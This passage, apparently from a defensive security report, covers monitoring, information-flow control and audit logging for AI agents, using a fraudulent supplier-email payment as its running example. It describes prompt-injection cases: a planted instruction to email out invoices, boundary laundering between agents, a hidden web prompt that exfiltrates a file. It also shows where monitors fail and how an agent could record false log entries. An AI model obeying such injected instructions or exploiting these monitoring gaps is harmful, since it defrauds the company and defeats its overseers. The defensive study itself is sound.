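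Simple checks did better than the monitor, but they only work when somebody can say exactly what a correct result looks like. Dubey wrote programs that recalculate a run's total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs, these programs caught 96% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 healthy runs. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures from those runs, so the fairer result is from 120 later runs, where the unchanged checks caught 93% of the failures and again flagged no healthy run.

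The study comes closest to security in a test on ATBench, a collection of agent runs that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs overall. It caught about half of those in which the agent exceeded its proper privileges, but only 4% of those that involved inaccurate information, which would include a false bank account.

### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

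A detector can have a low error rate and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and ten of them are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). On average, it would flag nine harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones each day.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

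Fewer than 1% of the alerts are true. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, reviewing one day's alerts takes 84 hours, which is a full day's work for more than ten people. Catching all ten harmful calls instead of nine would add only one true alert. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless calls.

This is called the base-rate problem, and it depends on how rare the harmful events are. If π is the share of events that are harmful, then

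share of alerts that are true = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Researchers usually test detectors on data with a far higher proportion of attacks than a company would expect to see. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. For TraceAegis, the proportion was about half. If a company handled 1,000 purchase requests a day and one was an attack, a false-positive rate of 7% would mean about 70 false alerts for each true one.

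Abbasi and colleagues also measured the effect with their own detectors. One of them combined the names of the tools an agent called with features such as the length of the run. It would score a random attacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of runs were attacked, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. About 12% of its alerts would be true if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 4% if they all resembled attacks. A language model generated these runs.

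Canale's study approaches the problem from the analysts' side and asks how many attacks each method finds before it produces more than ten false alarms a day. The answer is very few:

| Method | Attacks found at its normal setting | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and volume scores | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Isolation Forest | 36% | 270 | 3% |
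| Order of events | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |

The simulated company has 200 employees and about 35 attacks a day, so a real one would probably have an even worse ratio of true to false alarms. The logs also cover people, devices, services and software containers, but no AI agents. The methods would work the same way on an agent's logs, but the percentages would probably differ. Canale got much better results, finding 49% of attacks within the same limit, by combining weak signals about the same account and giving less weight to those that fire often.

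Another way to improve the ratio is to look only at actions where fraud is more common. Suppose one in 200 changes to a supplier's bank details is fraudulent. With the same error rates, the detector from the first calculation would raise about nine true alerts for every two false ones. Its error rates would probably be worse, though, because a fraudulent change is much harder to distinguish from a genuine change than from the other 999,000 calls.

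### When the description of normal is out of date

A baseline describes an agent with a particular model, prompt and set of tools. If the provider replaces the model, the new one may read more documents before acting, call tools in a different order or write longer messages. All of these are harmless departures from the baseline.

Dubey tested this by learning a baseline from one model, Qwen 2.5, and applying it to another, Llama 3.1, on the same tasks with the same tools. The monitor could no longer distinguish healthy runs from failed ones. It scored 0.527, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. With a new baseline learned from Llama 3.1's runs, it scored 0.885. Some agents may vary too much for even a new baseline to work. When Dubey raised the temperature, the setting for how random a model's output is, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy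 runs even though its baseline came from runs at that temperature.

New tools cause similar problems. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of known tools from their detectors to imitate an agent with new ones. As the share of recognisable tools fell from 100% to zero, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for a detector that combined tool names with other features, and from under 5% to 74% for one that used the order of calls. Most of the increase came from inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data, and hiding some tool names during training largely prevented it for the second detector. A company should therefore ask how a detector handles unknown tools.

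Buying a ready-trained detector doesn't avoid the problem. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on both normal and attacked synthetic runs, then tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a widely used security test for agents. None did better than chance, perhaps partly because the detectors had learned how the synthetic data were made. A detector trained on AgentDojo could learn a similar shortcut, since five fixed phrases appear in nearly all of its successful attacks and in none of its harmless runs.

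AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, so it needs no learned baseline. It did transfer to AgentDojo, but with an open model, only about 10% of its alerts would be true if 2% of runs were attacked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share rose to 32% on AgentDojo but was only 5% on the synthetic runs.

A company should store the model version, the prompt's fingerprint and the list of tools with each baseline, and learn a new baseline when any of them changes. Dubey's monitor fits a baseline in less than two seconds but needs at least 15 healthy runs, which a busy accounts-payable agent would produce within an hour. Until then the company has no reliable baseline, so it might have a person approve the agent's payments.

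Behaviour can also change without a new version of anything. This is often called agent drift, and it might happen because the agent's stored notes grow or its suppliers start writing longer emails. Suppose the number of records the agent reads per task rises by 2% a week. A baseline updated weekly will never raise an alert, because a rise of one or two records is tiny compared with a standard deviation of 8. After a year, however, the average will have risen from 40 to 112. A frozen baseline would flag the average task after about 24 weeks, but by then it would also have flagged many harmless tasks. A sensible compromise is to keep both baselines and have somebody investigate when they disagree. Dubey found that slow changes of goal within a single run escaped every monitor that relied on surprise at each step.

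### Learning from an agent that is already compromised

All of these methods assume that the runs they learn from are normal. Liu and colleagues generated their normal runs themselves, and Dubey used runs already known to be healthy. A company that trains a monitor on last week's logs doesn't know whether those runs were normal.

Suppose that before the company starts monitoring, an attacker adds an instruction to a file of supplier notes that the accounts-payable agent reads at the start of every task. The instruction is to email a copy of each invoice to an outside address. The novelty list will then include the attacker's address, the volume scores will allow for the extra emails, and the sequence model will predict an email after every invoice. The baseline can't reveal this attack because it was built from behaviour that already included it. If somebody later removes the instruction,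 the monitor may raise an alert because the emails have stopped.

A single manipulated training run can also distort what TraceAegis accepts as normal, because later runs never invalidate an order of calls that the system has learned. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the picture of normal behaviour only becomes more complete. But the manipulated run's order of calls stays acceptable until somebody removes the run and retrains the system. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dubey tests what happens when the training runs include an attack.

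The company can reduce the risk by learning the first baseline from test tasks with emails and invoices it has prepared itself, before the agent reads anything from outside. Test tasks will be less varied than real work, so there will be more false alerts at first. It also helps if people can read what the system has learned. A reviewer would probably notice a rule such as "after reading an invoice, email it to this address", but would not spot the same behaviour in an average and a standard deviation.

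### An ordinary-looking payment

Even with a clean and current baseline, a departure from it may be harmless. Canale also tested the methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a period when a team of testers broke into accounts. The novelty and volume scores found 37% of the break-ins but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they found none. People there routinely log in to machines they have never used before, and the testers' logins looked the same.

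The supplier email has the opposite problem, because the harmful action is hardly unusual. The agent reads one email, looks up one invoice, changes one bank account and creates one payment. The number of records and the hour's overall activity are normal, and the $40,000 is exactly what the company owes. The calls also come in the same order as when a supplier really has changed banks, so the agent's behaviour looks the same whether the change is genuine or fraudulent. Similarly, a detector of unregistered agents can't distinguish agents from ordinary scripts that behave the same way.

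A rule in the style of TraceAegis might be that the agent creates a payment when the supplier is in the ledger and the invoice is due. Both conditions hold, so this payment would not break the rule. AlignmentCheck's question doesn't help either, because Maria asked the agent to pay the invoices that were due, and paying this one appears to serve her request.

The only departure from normal is that the agent has never paid this account before. Suppose the company has 1,200 suppliers and 5% of them change banks each year. An alert on new accounts would then go off about 60 times a year for genuine changes and perhaps once for a fraud. The alert doesn't distinguish between the two, but it is still worth having as a reason to ring the supplier, because 60 calls a year is not much work.

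Dubey reaches the same limit by studying failures. A wrong value that is plausible and correctly formed can't be detected from a record of the agent's steps alone; it has to be compared with something outside the run. One of Dubey's checks requires every sum of money the agent states to come from a tool result it received, or from arithmetic on such results. If the company extended that check to bank accounts, the fraudster's account number would pass, because the agent received it from the tool that reads the email.

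## How can a security team tell which inputs shaped an action?

The tool an account number came from matters because anyone can email the company's inbox, but only a few clerks can write to the supplier file. If the agent's software recorded which tool supplied the number, the payment system could treat a number from an email differently from the same number in the supplier file.

A security team can use information-flow control, a long-established programming method, to track which inputs shaped an action. The software labels each piece of data, passes the label on whenever it copies or combines the data, and checks the label before doing anything important. An integrity label shows how much the company trusts the data's source.

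### Labels that travel with the data

The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). When software combines data from several sources, the result takes the label of the least trusted one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this as a "join":

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

A summary of nine ledger entries and one email is therefore untrusted, and it stays untrusted through any further processing. A more detailed scheme labels each piece of data with a list of everyone who could have written it, and merges these lists when data is combined. The summary's label would then include the ledger clerks and everyone outside the organisation.

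A sensitive tool sets a minimum label for each of its arguments. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, give the example of a tool that sends messages. It could insist on a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message. A payment tool could work the same way:

| Argument | Where the agent got it | Label | What the tool requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Ledger | Trusted | Trusted | Passes |
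| Amount | Email | Untrusted | Any label | Passes |
| Bank account | Email | Untrusted | Trusted | Fails |

One argument fails, so the software holds the payment. The company lets the amount come from the email because it can limit the damage from a wrong amount in other ways. The money would still go to a real supplier and stay under the agent's limit, and the company could probably get it back. Recovering money from a stranger's account is much harder.

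This check doesn't depend on recognising an attack, because it gives the same result whether the email contains instructions aimed at software, a lie or a genuine change of bank. A clerk then rings the supplier on the number already on file. If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk enters the new account in the supplier file, where the agent can read it as trusted data. Researchers call this step endorsement. Only this step turns untrusted data into trusted data, so the company should let very few people do it, and preferably no agents.

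### What a language model does to the labels

In ordinary software, labels are easy to pass from inputs to results. If a line of code multiplies a price by a quantity, the result depends only on those two values. But a language model reads all its sources as one sequence of text, and nobody can tell from outside which of them produced a particular word of its output.

The safe assumption is that every input the agent has read shaped the action. Under that assumption, once the agent reads one email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, including a payment to a different supplier five minutes later. Most invoices arrive by email, so a company that held every untrusted payment would hold nearly all its payments.

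Searching the agent's output for copied text is unreliable because models paraphrase, summarise and translate. An email can also influence a payment without supplying any of its details. Suppose the ledger contains a duplicate invoice, and an email says that finance wants it paid today. The agent takes the amount and the account from the ledger, so every argument in the payment call is labelled as trusted, but the agent would not have paid without the email. Researchers call this kind of influence an implicit flow.

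### Planning before reading

One solution is to choose the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design for this called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). It consists of two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code. The first model sees only Maria's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program like this one:

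```
email   = read_email(from_supplier)
details = second_model("Find the invoice number and account", email)
invoice = look_up_invoice(details.invoice_number)
create_payment(amount=invoice.amount, account=details.account)
```

The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The second model reads the email but has no tools. An instruction in the email to update the supplier's bank details has little effect, because the second model can return only the values the program asked for, and the first model never sees those values.

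That alone would not save the $40,000, because the second model could read the email correctly and return the fraudster's account number, and the program would pay it. CaMeL therefore also labels the values. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the design, explains that the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call.

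Someone has to write a policy that tests the right value. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a recipient's address taken from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label, but the policy tests only the message's subject and body, so it allows the message. A payment policy with the same gap would allow a payment to a fraudster.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how well the separation works without any policies. They divided the tools for each of AgentDojo's 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks among several cooperating agents, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when every agent used it. GPT-4.1's rate fell the most, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues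 warn that stronger attacks might have worked.

On 112 tasks from a test about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL also reduced the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL sets the plan in advance. If an ordinary agent looks up an invoice and finds that it is disputed, it can decide to read the correspondence. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already includes that step. Developers also have to describe exactly what each tool returns, because the first model writes code to handle results it will never see.

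Untrusted data can still influence what the program does. If the program is written to pay today when the email marks the invoice as urgent, the email's content determines which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some implicit flows, so a value that depends on an untrusted condition can keep a trusted label.

### When one agent instructs another

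CaMeL protects a single agent, but the company splits its payments between an accounts-payable agent and a treasury agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a failure in a system of three agents, all using CaMeL, in which one agent coordinated the other two, which handled a database and notifications. A user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarising the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

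The database agent and the coordinator kept this text away from their planning models, but the coordinator then pasted it into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, provided users can freely ask for one step to feed into another. In accounts payable, it would happen if the first agent copied the supplier's email into its request to the treasury agent.

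The remedy splits each request into two parts. The written instruction may not contain anything that came from a tool. Everything else travels separately as labelled values, which are hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. No attack succeeded against this version, and its completion rate on the industrial tasks was on average only 3.2 points lower than with CaMeL on each agent alone.

### Hiding only the untrusted parts

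FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, lets an agent keep planning as it works. A payments agent would be awkward to use if it couldn't change its plan. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#email_1`. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the data's trust label goes with it. Trusted results go straight into the conversation, so the agent can still respond to a note in a trusted ledger that an invoice is in dispute.

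When the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a separate model that has no tools, and the software restricts the form of the answer. A yes or no gives an attacker far less room to manipulate the agent than free text, so a policy may accept such an answer in a sensitive decision. But a single yes is enough for some frauds. For example, if the agent asks whether the supplier has confirmed its new account, the fraudster's email will produce a yes.

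With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same policies enforced, and 16% more using o1, an early reasoning model. Without the policies, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tried, including FIDES.

FIDES depends on the user's requests, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions being trustworthy, so it offers no protection against an attacker who rewrites a tool description. Its formal guarantee also covers only data that passes directly from one value to another. Ruling out implicit flows would come close to banning sensitive actions after any sensitive read, which FIDES's designers consider too restrictive.

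### Checking the finished call

CaMeL and FIDES both require a company to rebuild how its agent plans. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the planning unchanged. Just before each tool call runs, its software freezes the call so that nothing can change it, then applies two checks.

The first check looks for a path from untrusted data to the action. The software compares each argument with the values that earlier tools returned and links the matches in a graph. If it finds a path, it works out the least disruptive way to break it, which in practice usually means blocking the call. The matching can miss paraphrased or translated text, or text that an attacker has split into pieces.

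The second check is whether the agent has permission to take the action. The software works out what the agent may do in this task from the authenticated request, without using anything the model has written. The limits can cover resources, arguments, budget and expiry. In Maria's run, if the limits allow the agent to pay due invoices only to accounts in the supplier file, a payment to the fraudster's account fails the check. If they allow it to pay due invoices but don't mention accounts, the fraudulent payment could pass.

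Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight security benchmarks with three models. These are the AgentDojo results, with the attack figure taken from whichever group of attacks worked best:

| | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence: attacks that succeeded | 48.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| No defence: tasks completed | 62.6% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| CaMeL: attacks that succeeded | 0.3% | 28.1% | 36.1% |
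| CaMeL: tasks completed | 35.1% | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| PACE: attacks that succeeded | 0% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| PACE: tasks completed | 59.7% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

CaMeL's figures here are surprisingly poor, given that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. Li and colleagues ran the competing designs themselves, so a poor setup could explain part of the gap. On WASP, a test that uses web tasks, FIDES did worse than no defence with all three models. That may be due more to the policies used in the test than to the design, but a company would have to write its own policies too.

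Attack success rates without defences are just as hard to reconcile. Every attack in the worst group succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, but none succeeded against GPT-5.5 when Peters-Gill and colleagues used a version of the same benchmark. Results depend so heavily on the choice of attacks that only comparisons within one study are very informative.

Li and colleagues also searched for new attacks aimed at PACE. They got an undefended agent to take 21 of 30 forbidden actions, but an agent defended by PACE took none. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

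### The cost of holding too much

PACE's path check reduces task completion far more than its permission check does. Li and colleagues switched parts of the system on and off over 1,167 cases with the Qwen model. On AgentDojo, either check alone stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from 77% to 14% with the path check and to 65% with the permission check. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 calls (88%), and an agent with only this check completed no tasks. Nearly everything an office agent does follows from something it has read, so a path from untrusted data to an action is normal.

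The version of PACE in the table therefore lets the permission check restore calls that the path check has blocked. This keeps the loss under three points on the full benchmarks, but in the smaller study PACE still reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed from 67% to 33%. Li and colleagues' strongest proof, that every cut stays in place, applies only to a stricter version that they did not test. For the accounts-payable agent, the results suggest that an exact statement of which accounts it may pay is more useful than a complete map of what it has read.

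The company can estimate how much work a rule will create before adopting it. Suppose it pays 200 emailed invoices a day, and a clerk needs three minutes to clear each held payment. Holding every payment that an email influenced would take ten hours of work a day. Holding only payments to accounts outside the supplier file would require about 60 calls a year, the same number as an alert on new accounts. Too many holds can also make the company less safe. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop examining them.

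### Influence that leaves no copy

Neither the supplier file nor the permission check helps much with the duplicate invoice, because its account and amount are both in order. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) look for this kind of influence after the run. Their tool, NeuroTaint, reads the log, including the agent's written reasoning, and works backwards from each sensitive call.

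NeuroTaint first checks the call's arguments for untrusted content. It looks for a random marker that it attached to the source, for strings of characters shared with the source, and for similar meaning, including similarity to a single passage of a long document. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call. For the duplicate invoice, the model should judge that it would not, which would identify the email as a cause even though none of its words appear in the payment.

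Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted input influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. It detected 37 of the 40 that needed the replacement test. FIDES, used as a detector for comparison, found 108 of the 200 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it is designed to block calls under a policy, not to establish whether a source actually influenced one.

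These are detection rates. NeuroTaint does not block anything, so it has no attack success rate of its own and does not affect the tasks completed. It also uses one model to estimate what another would otherwise have done. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, lists both NeuroTaint and FIDES as not yet peer reviewed.

The company's payments wait for the day's batch, and NeuroTaint adds about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, so an audit after the agent acts could probably finish before the money leaves. NeuroTaint would flag the $40,000 payment, but also a genuine change of bank, because the evidence would be the same.

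### Text that waits in memory

Agents often keep notes for later tasks. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads the fraudulent email on Monday and writes in its notes that the supplier has a new account. On Thursday the supplier's invoice falls due and the agent consults its notes. The email isn't among Thursday's inputs, so the account number comes from the agent's own notes, which the software might well label as trusted.

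One of Cai and colleagues' scenarios has the same structure. An agent built on Mem0, a memory system, stores a financial forecast on the first day and uses it in a report on the fourth. FIDES had only the record of the later session, so it had no source to connect to the report. NeuroTaint saves the label with the stored text and restores it when the agent reads the text again. Even so, NeuroTaint missed more cases on Mem0 than on any other framework, finding 7 of 10.

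PACE treats everything in memory as untrusted. This is safe, but it gives a clerk's confirmation from last week the same standing as a stranger's email. Saved labels preserve the difference until the agent starts to summarise. If it condenses a month of notes into one paragraph and just one note came from an email, the join rule makes the whole paragraph untrusted. After a few months, little in the agent's memory would still be trusted.

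It is simpler to keep bank account details out of the agent's notes and have the agent read them from the supplier file every time. The company should also be able to find and delete every note derived from a particular email, because blocking Thursday's payment leaves the false note in place for the next invoice.

### A model that registers where words came from

All of these designs work around a model that can't reliably tell its sources apart. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, change the model itself. The application marks every token, meaning a word or part of a word, with one of four origins:

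- the operator's instructions
- the model's own earlier output
- the user's request and other permitted content
- untrusted content from outside

The model learns a set of numbers for each origin and adds them to the numbers that represent the token. Most of the protection, however, comes from a change to attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token influences the current one. When token i looks back at token j, the score becomes

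score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first part is the usual relevance score, which depends on the tokens' content. B is a table with one entry for each pair of origins r. At the start of training, the entries are large negative numbers where the user's tokens or the model's own tokens attend to untrusted ones, and zero everywhere else. The model converts scores to weights with an exponential function, so an entry of −10 would cut an untrusted token's weight by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the others.

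With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, attack success fell from 32.5% to under 1% on attacks like those in training, and from between 17% and 24% to almost zero on three unfamiliar sets. Attacks that Zhang and colleagues optimised with full access to the model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about half against the original model. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For Mistral-7B, one of the other three models, the share was 43%.

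The attack results depend on unusually precise labels. Zhang and colleagues built the training data and the matching test by inserting an attack into an ordinary document and marking only the attack as untrusted. A company can't do this with the supplier's email, because it doesn't know which sentence is the attack. If it marks the whole email as untrusted, the invoice number will also have little effect on the model. Zhang and colleagues concede that the design suppresses legitimate data along with instructions. If the company marks the email as permitted content, the design no longer protects against the attack.

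The tests also covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters on text tasks, and none involved agents using tools. A company needs a model's weights to make these changes, which rules out most models it rents from a provider.

### A valid signature on a false statement

A label is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of where the data came from. For data from outside, a digital signature can help. The sender signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If the supplier signed its emails, the company could reject a message from an impostor who lacked the supplier's private key.

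A signature shows which system sent the data, but not whether the data is true. A fraudster who has taken over the supplier's email system can send a correctly signed message with a false account number. An honest employee of the supplier can also mistype a digit and sign the message.

Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what influences a decision and what supports it. In their example, a false item in an agent's memory causes an action but doesn't support it. NeuroTaint could show that the email led the agent to pay the new account, but it would show the same thing if the supplier had really changed accounts. Support for the change has to come from something the email's author couldn't have written, such as the supplier's answer when a clerk calls the number on file.

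The supplier file has the same weakness as a signed email. The company labels it as trusted because only clerks can write to it, but a clerk could have believed a similar email last month and updated the file without ringing anyone. The agent would then read the fraudster's account from a file labelled as trusted, and every payment to that supplier would pass the check until somebody noticed.

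## What should be recorded while an agent runs, and can the record be believed?

When somebody notices the wrong account, the company has to work out how it got into the supplier file and which payments went to it. The payment system's log lists the payments, but it can't show that the account number first arrived in an email. The company needs the trace, which links every step of the task, to find that out.

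### The trace of one payment

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a ledger lookup, with its start time, its duration and an identifier for the operation that triggered it. Software uses these identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree with Maria's request at the top. If the accounts-payable agent hands the payment to the treasury agent, it must also pass on the trace's identifier. Otherwise the payment ends up in a separate trace with no visible link to the email.

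Leaving out the model calls between steps, a full trace of the $40,000 payment would look something like this:

| Time | Span | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Model call | The model version that answered, fingerprints of the prompt and tool descriptions, and the model's choice to open the inbox |
| 09:01 | Email read | The message's identifier, sender and text, and its untrusted label |
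| 09:01 | Ledger lookup | The invoice number, the amount, the due date and the account on file |
| 09:02 | Payment request | The supplier, the amount, the new account number, and the token naming Maria and the agent |
| 09:02 | Policy decision | The version of the payment rules, the values they compared, and the result ("allowed") |

An investigator could see from this that the agent paid a different account from the one on file, that the number came from the email, and that no rule compared the two accounts.

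*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that should be recorded under compliance guidance: the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it accessed and how sensitive that data is, the operation, the result of the policy check, and a timestamp. The software should also write each entry when the event happens. If entries are written only when the task ends, an agent that crashes halfway may leave no record.

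### What the common format leaves out

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, gives software a common format for traces. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the names of spans and fields, so a company can search traces from different agent frameworks in the same way. An agent's run becomes an `invoke_agent` span, and each tool call within it becomes an `execute_tool` span.

The conventions are unfinished. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post from the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Field names may still change, so a company should note which version its software uses. Otherwise, a search written this year may miss payments recorded next year.

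Default settings can leave out details that an investigation needs. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the arguments and results of tool calls optional because they may be sensitive. A trace that follows the defaults would show that an agent called a payment tool, but not which account it paid or how much.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from the same month, lists eight operations, but none for a policy decision or a human approval. The agent span has fields for the agent's name, version and conversation, but none for the person it acts for. Neither document has a field for integrity labels. Companies, including vendors, can and do add their own fields. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent platform, describes approvals as spans nested under the agent's turn. But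 a search written for one vendor's extra fields may not work on another's.

A draft on agent identity from the IETF's WIMSE working group has a similar gap. Its seven minimum fields for an audit record include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A company could meet both minimum requirements and still have no record of where a payment went.

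### Four places to make the record

The company can record the agent's activity in several places, and each has blind spots:

| Where | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Prompts, model answers, notes and tool calls | What a script does after the agent starts it, and anything a compromised agent omits or invents |
| A gateway between the agent and its models and tools | Every call that passes through, and whether a policy blocked it | Work inside the agent, and calls that bypass the gateway |
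| The operating system | Programs, files and network connections, including those of scripts | The reason for any of them, and events on other machines |
| The receiving service | The payment request and the token that came with it | The email, the agent's earlier steps, and requests that never arrived |

Most agent frameworks record from inside the agent's software, where the task is easiest to follow. But *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can bypass this monitoring. The log might show that the agent successfully ran a script, but not that the script sent the supplier file to an outside address.

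A gateway can log an agent's calls without relying on the agent to report them. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, a vendor's description of its own product, says the gateway logs every model and tool call that passes through it. For tool calls, it also logs the identity used and outcomes such as "denied by policy". Wang acknowledges that a gateway misses planning, document retrieval and tools that run locally. The company can at least make the payment system accept connections only from the gateway, so the agent can't make a payment without going through it.

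AgentSight records an agent's activity from the operating system. It reads the agent's decrypted exchanges with the model and links them to system events by checking which program started which, whether an event followed the model's answer within a fraction of a second, and whether a filename, address or command in the answer reappears in the event. In one demonstration, a software project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which a second language model correctly identified as an attack. Recording slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

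A single demonstration gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The method would also help little in the supplier email case, because the harmful step is an ordinary connection to the payment system. It is more useful for agents that can run scripts.

Comparing records from different places can help narrow down why the $40,000 is missing. If the payment system has a request with the agent's token but the agent's log has no matching call, someone may have copied the token, or the agent may have acted outside its log. If the records match, token theft is less likely, and the investigator can read the email to see whether it was fraudulent or the agent misread a genuine one.

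### How a hash chain exposes changes

An administrator, or an attacker with an administrator's access, could edit any of these records afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) both use one. With small differences between the two, it works like this:

1. The log starts from a fixed value, such as the word "GENESIS".
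2. When an event happens, the software gives it the next number, n.
3. The software computes a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, of the previous entry's hash, the number and the event's details: hash(n) = H(hash(n−1), n, details(n)).
4. It stores this hash with the entry and uses it to compute the next one.
5. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match.

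Suppose the payment request is entry 4, and someone replaces the fraudster's account number with the supplier's real one. The hash of entry 4 then no longer matches the entry's details. If the person also replaces that hash, entry 5 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash. One defence is a hash that can't be computed without a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain of these hashes against five kinds of tampering, including changing, deleting and reordering entries. The checker detected all 500 attempts. This mainly confirms that the software works, since the result follows from the mathematics as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. None of the attempts removed the newest entries, which would leave a shorter chain in which every hash still matched.

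The other defence, which *aiAuthZ* supports, is to copy the newest hash regularly to storage that the log's administrator can't change. A rewritten or shortened log will then no longer match the copy. If the company does this every hour, an intruder could still rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected.

These techniques are well established but not yet common in research on agents. Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they surveyed reported protecting their traces with such techniques.

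### An unaltered record can still be wrong

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If the agent writes "supplier confirmed the new account by phone" when nobody rang, the chain preserves the false statement. The chain also remains valid if the agent makes a payment and writes nothing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event will.

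Auditors deal with this by comparing records that different people or systems wrote. Zhao applies the idea to an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, the firm must first specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The example then follows individual emails with attachments:

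- For one email, the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway all agree on the recipient and the attachment. The server's log also shows that a person approved them beforehand.
- For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the authorization server has no approval that covers the email. This one email disproves the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete.
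- For a third, the agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Nobody can tell whether the email followed the policy.

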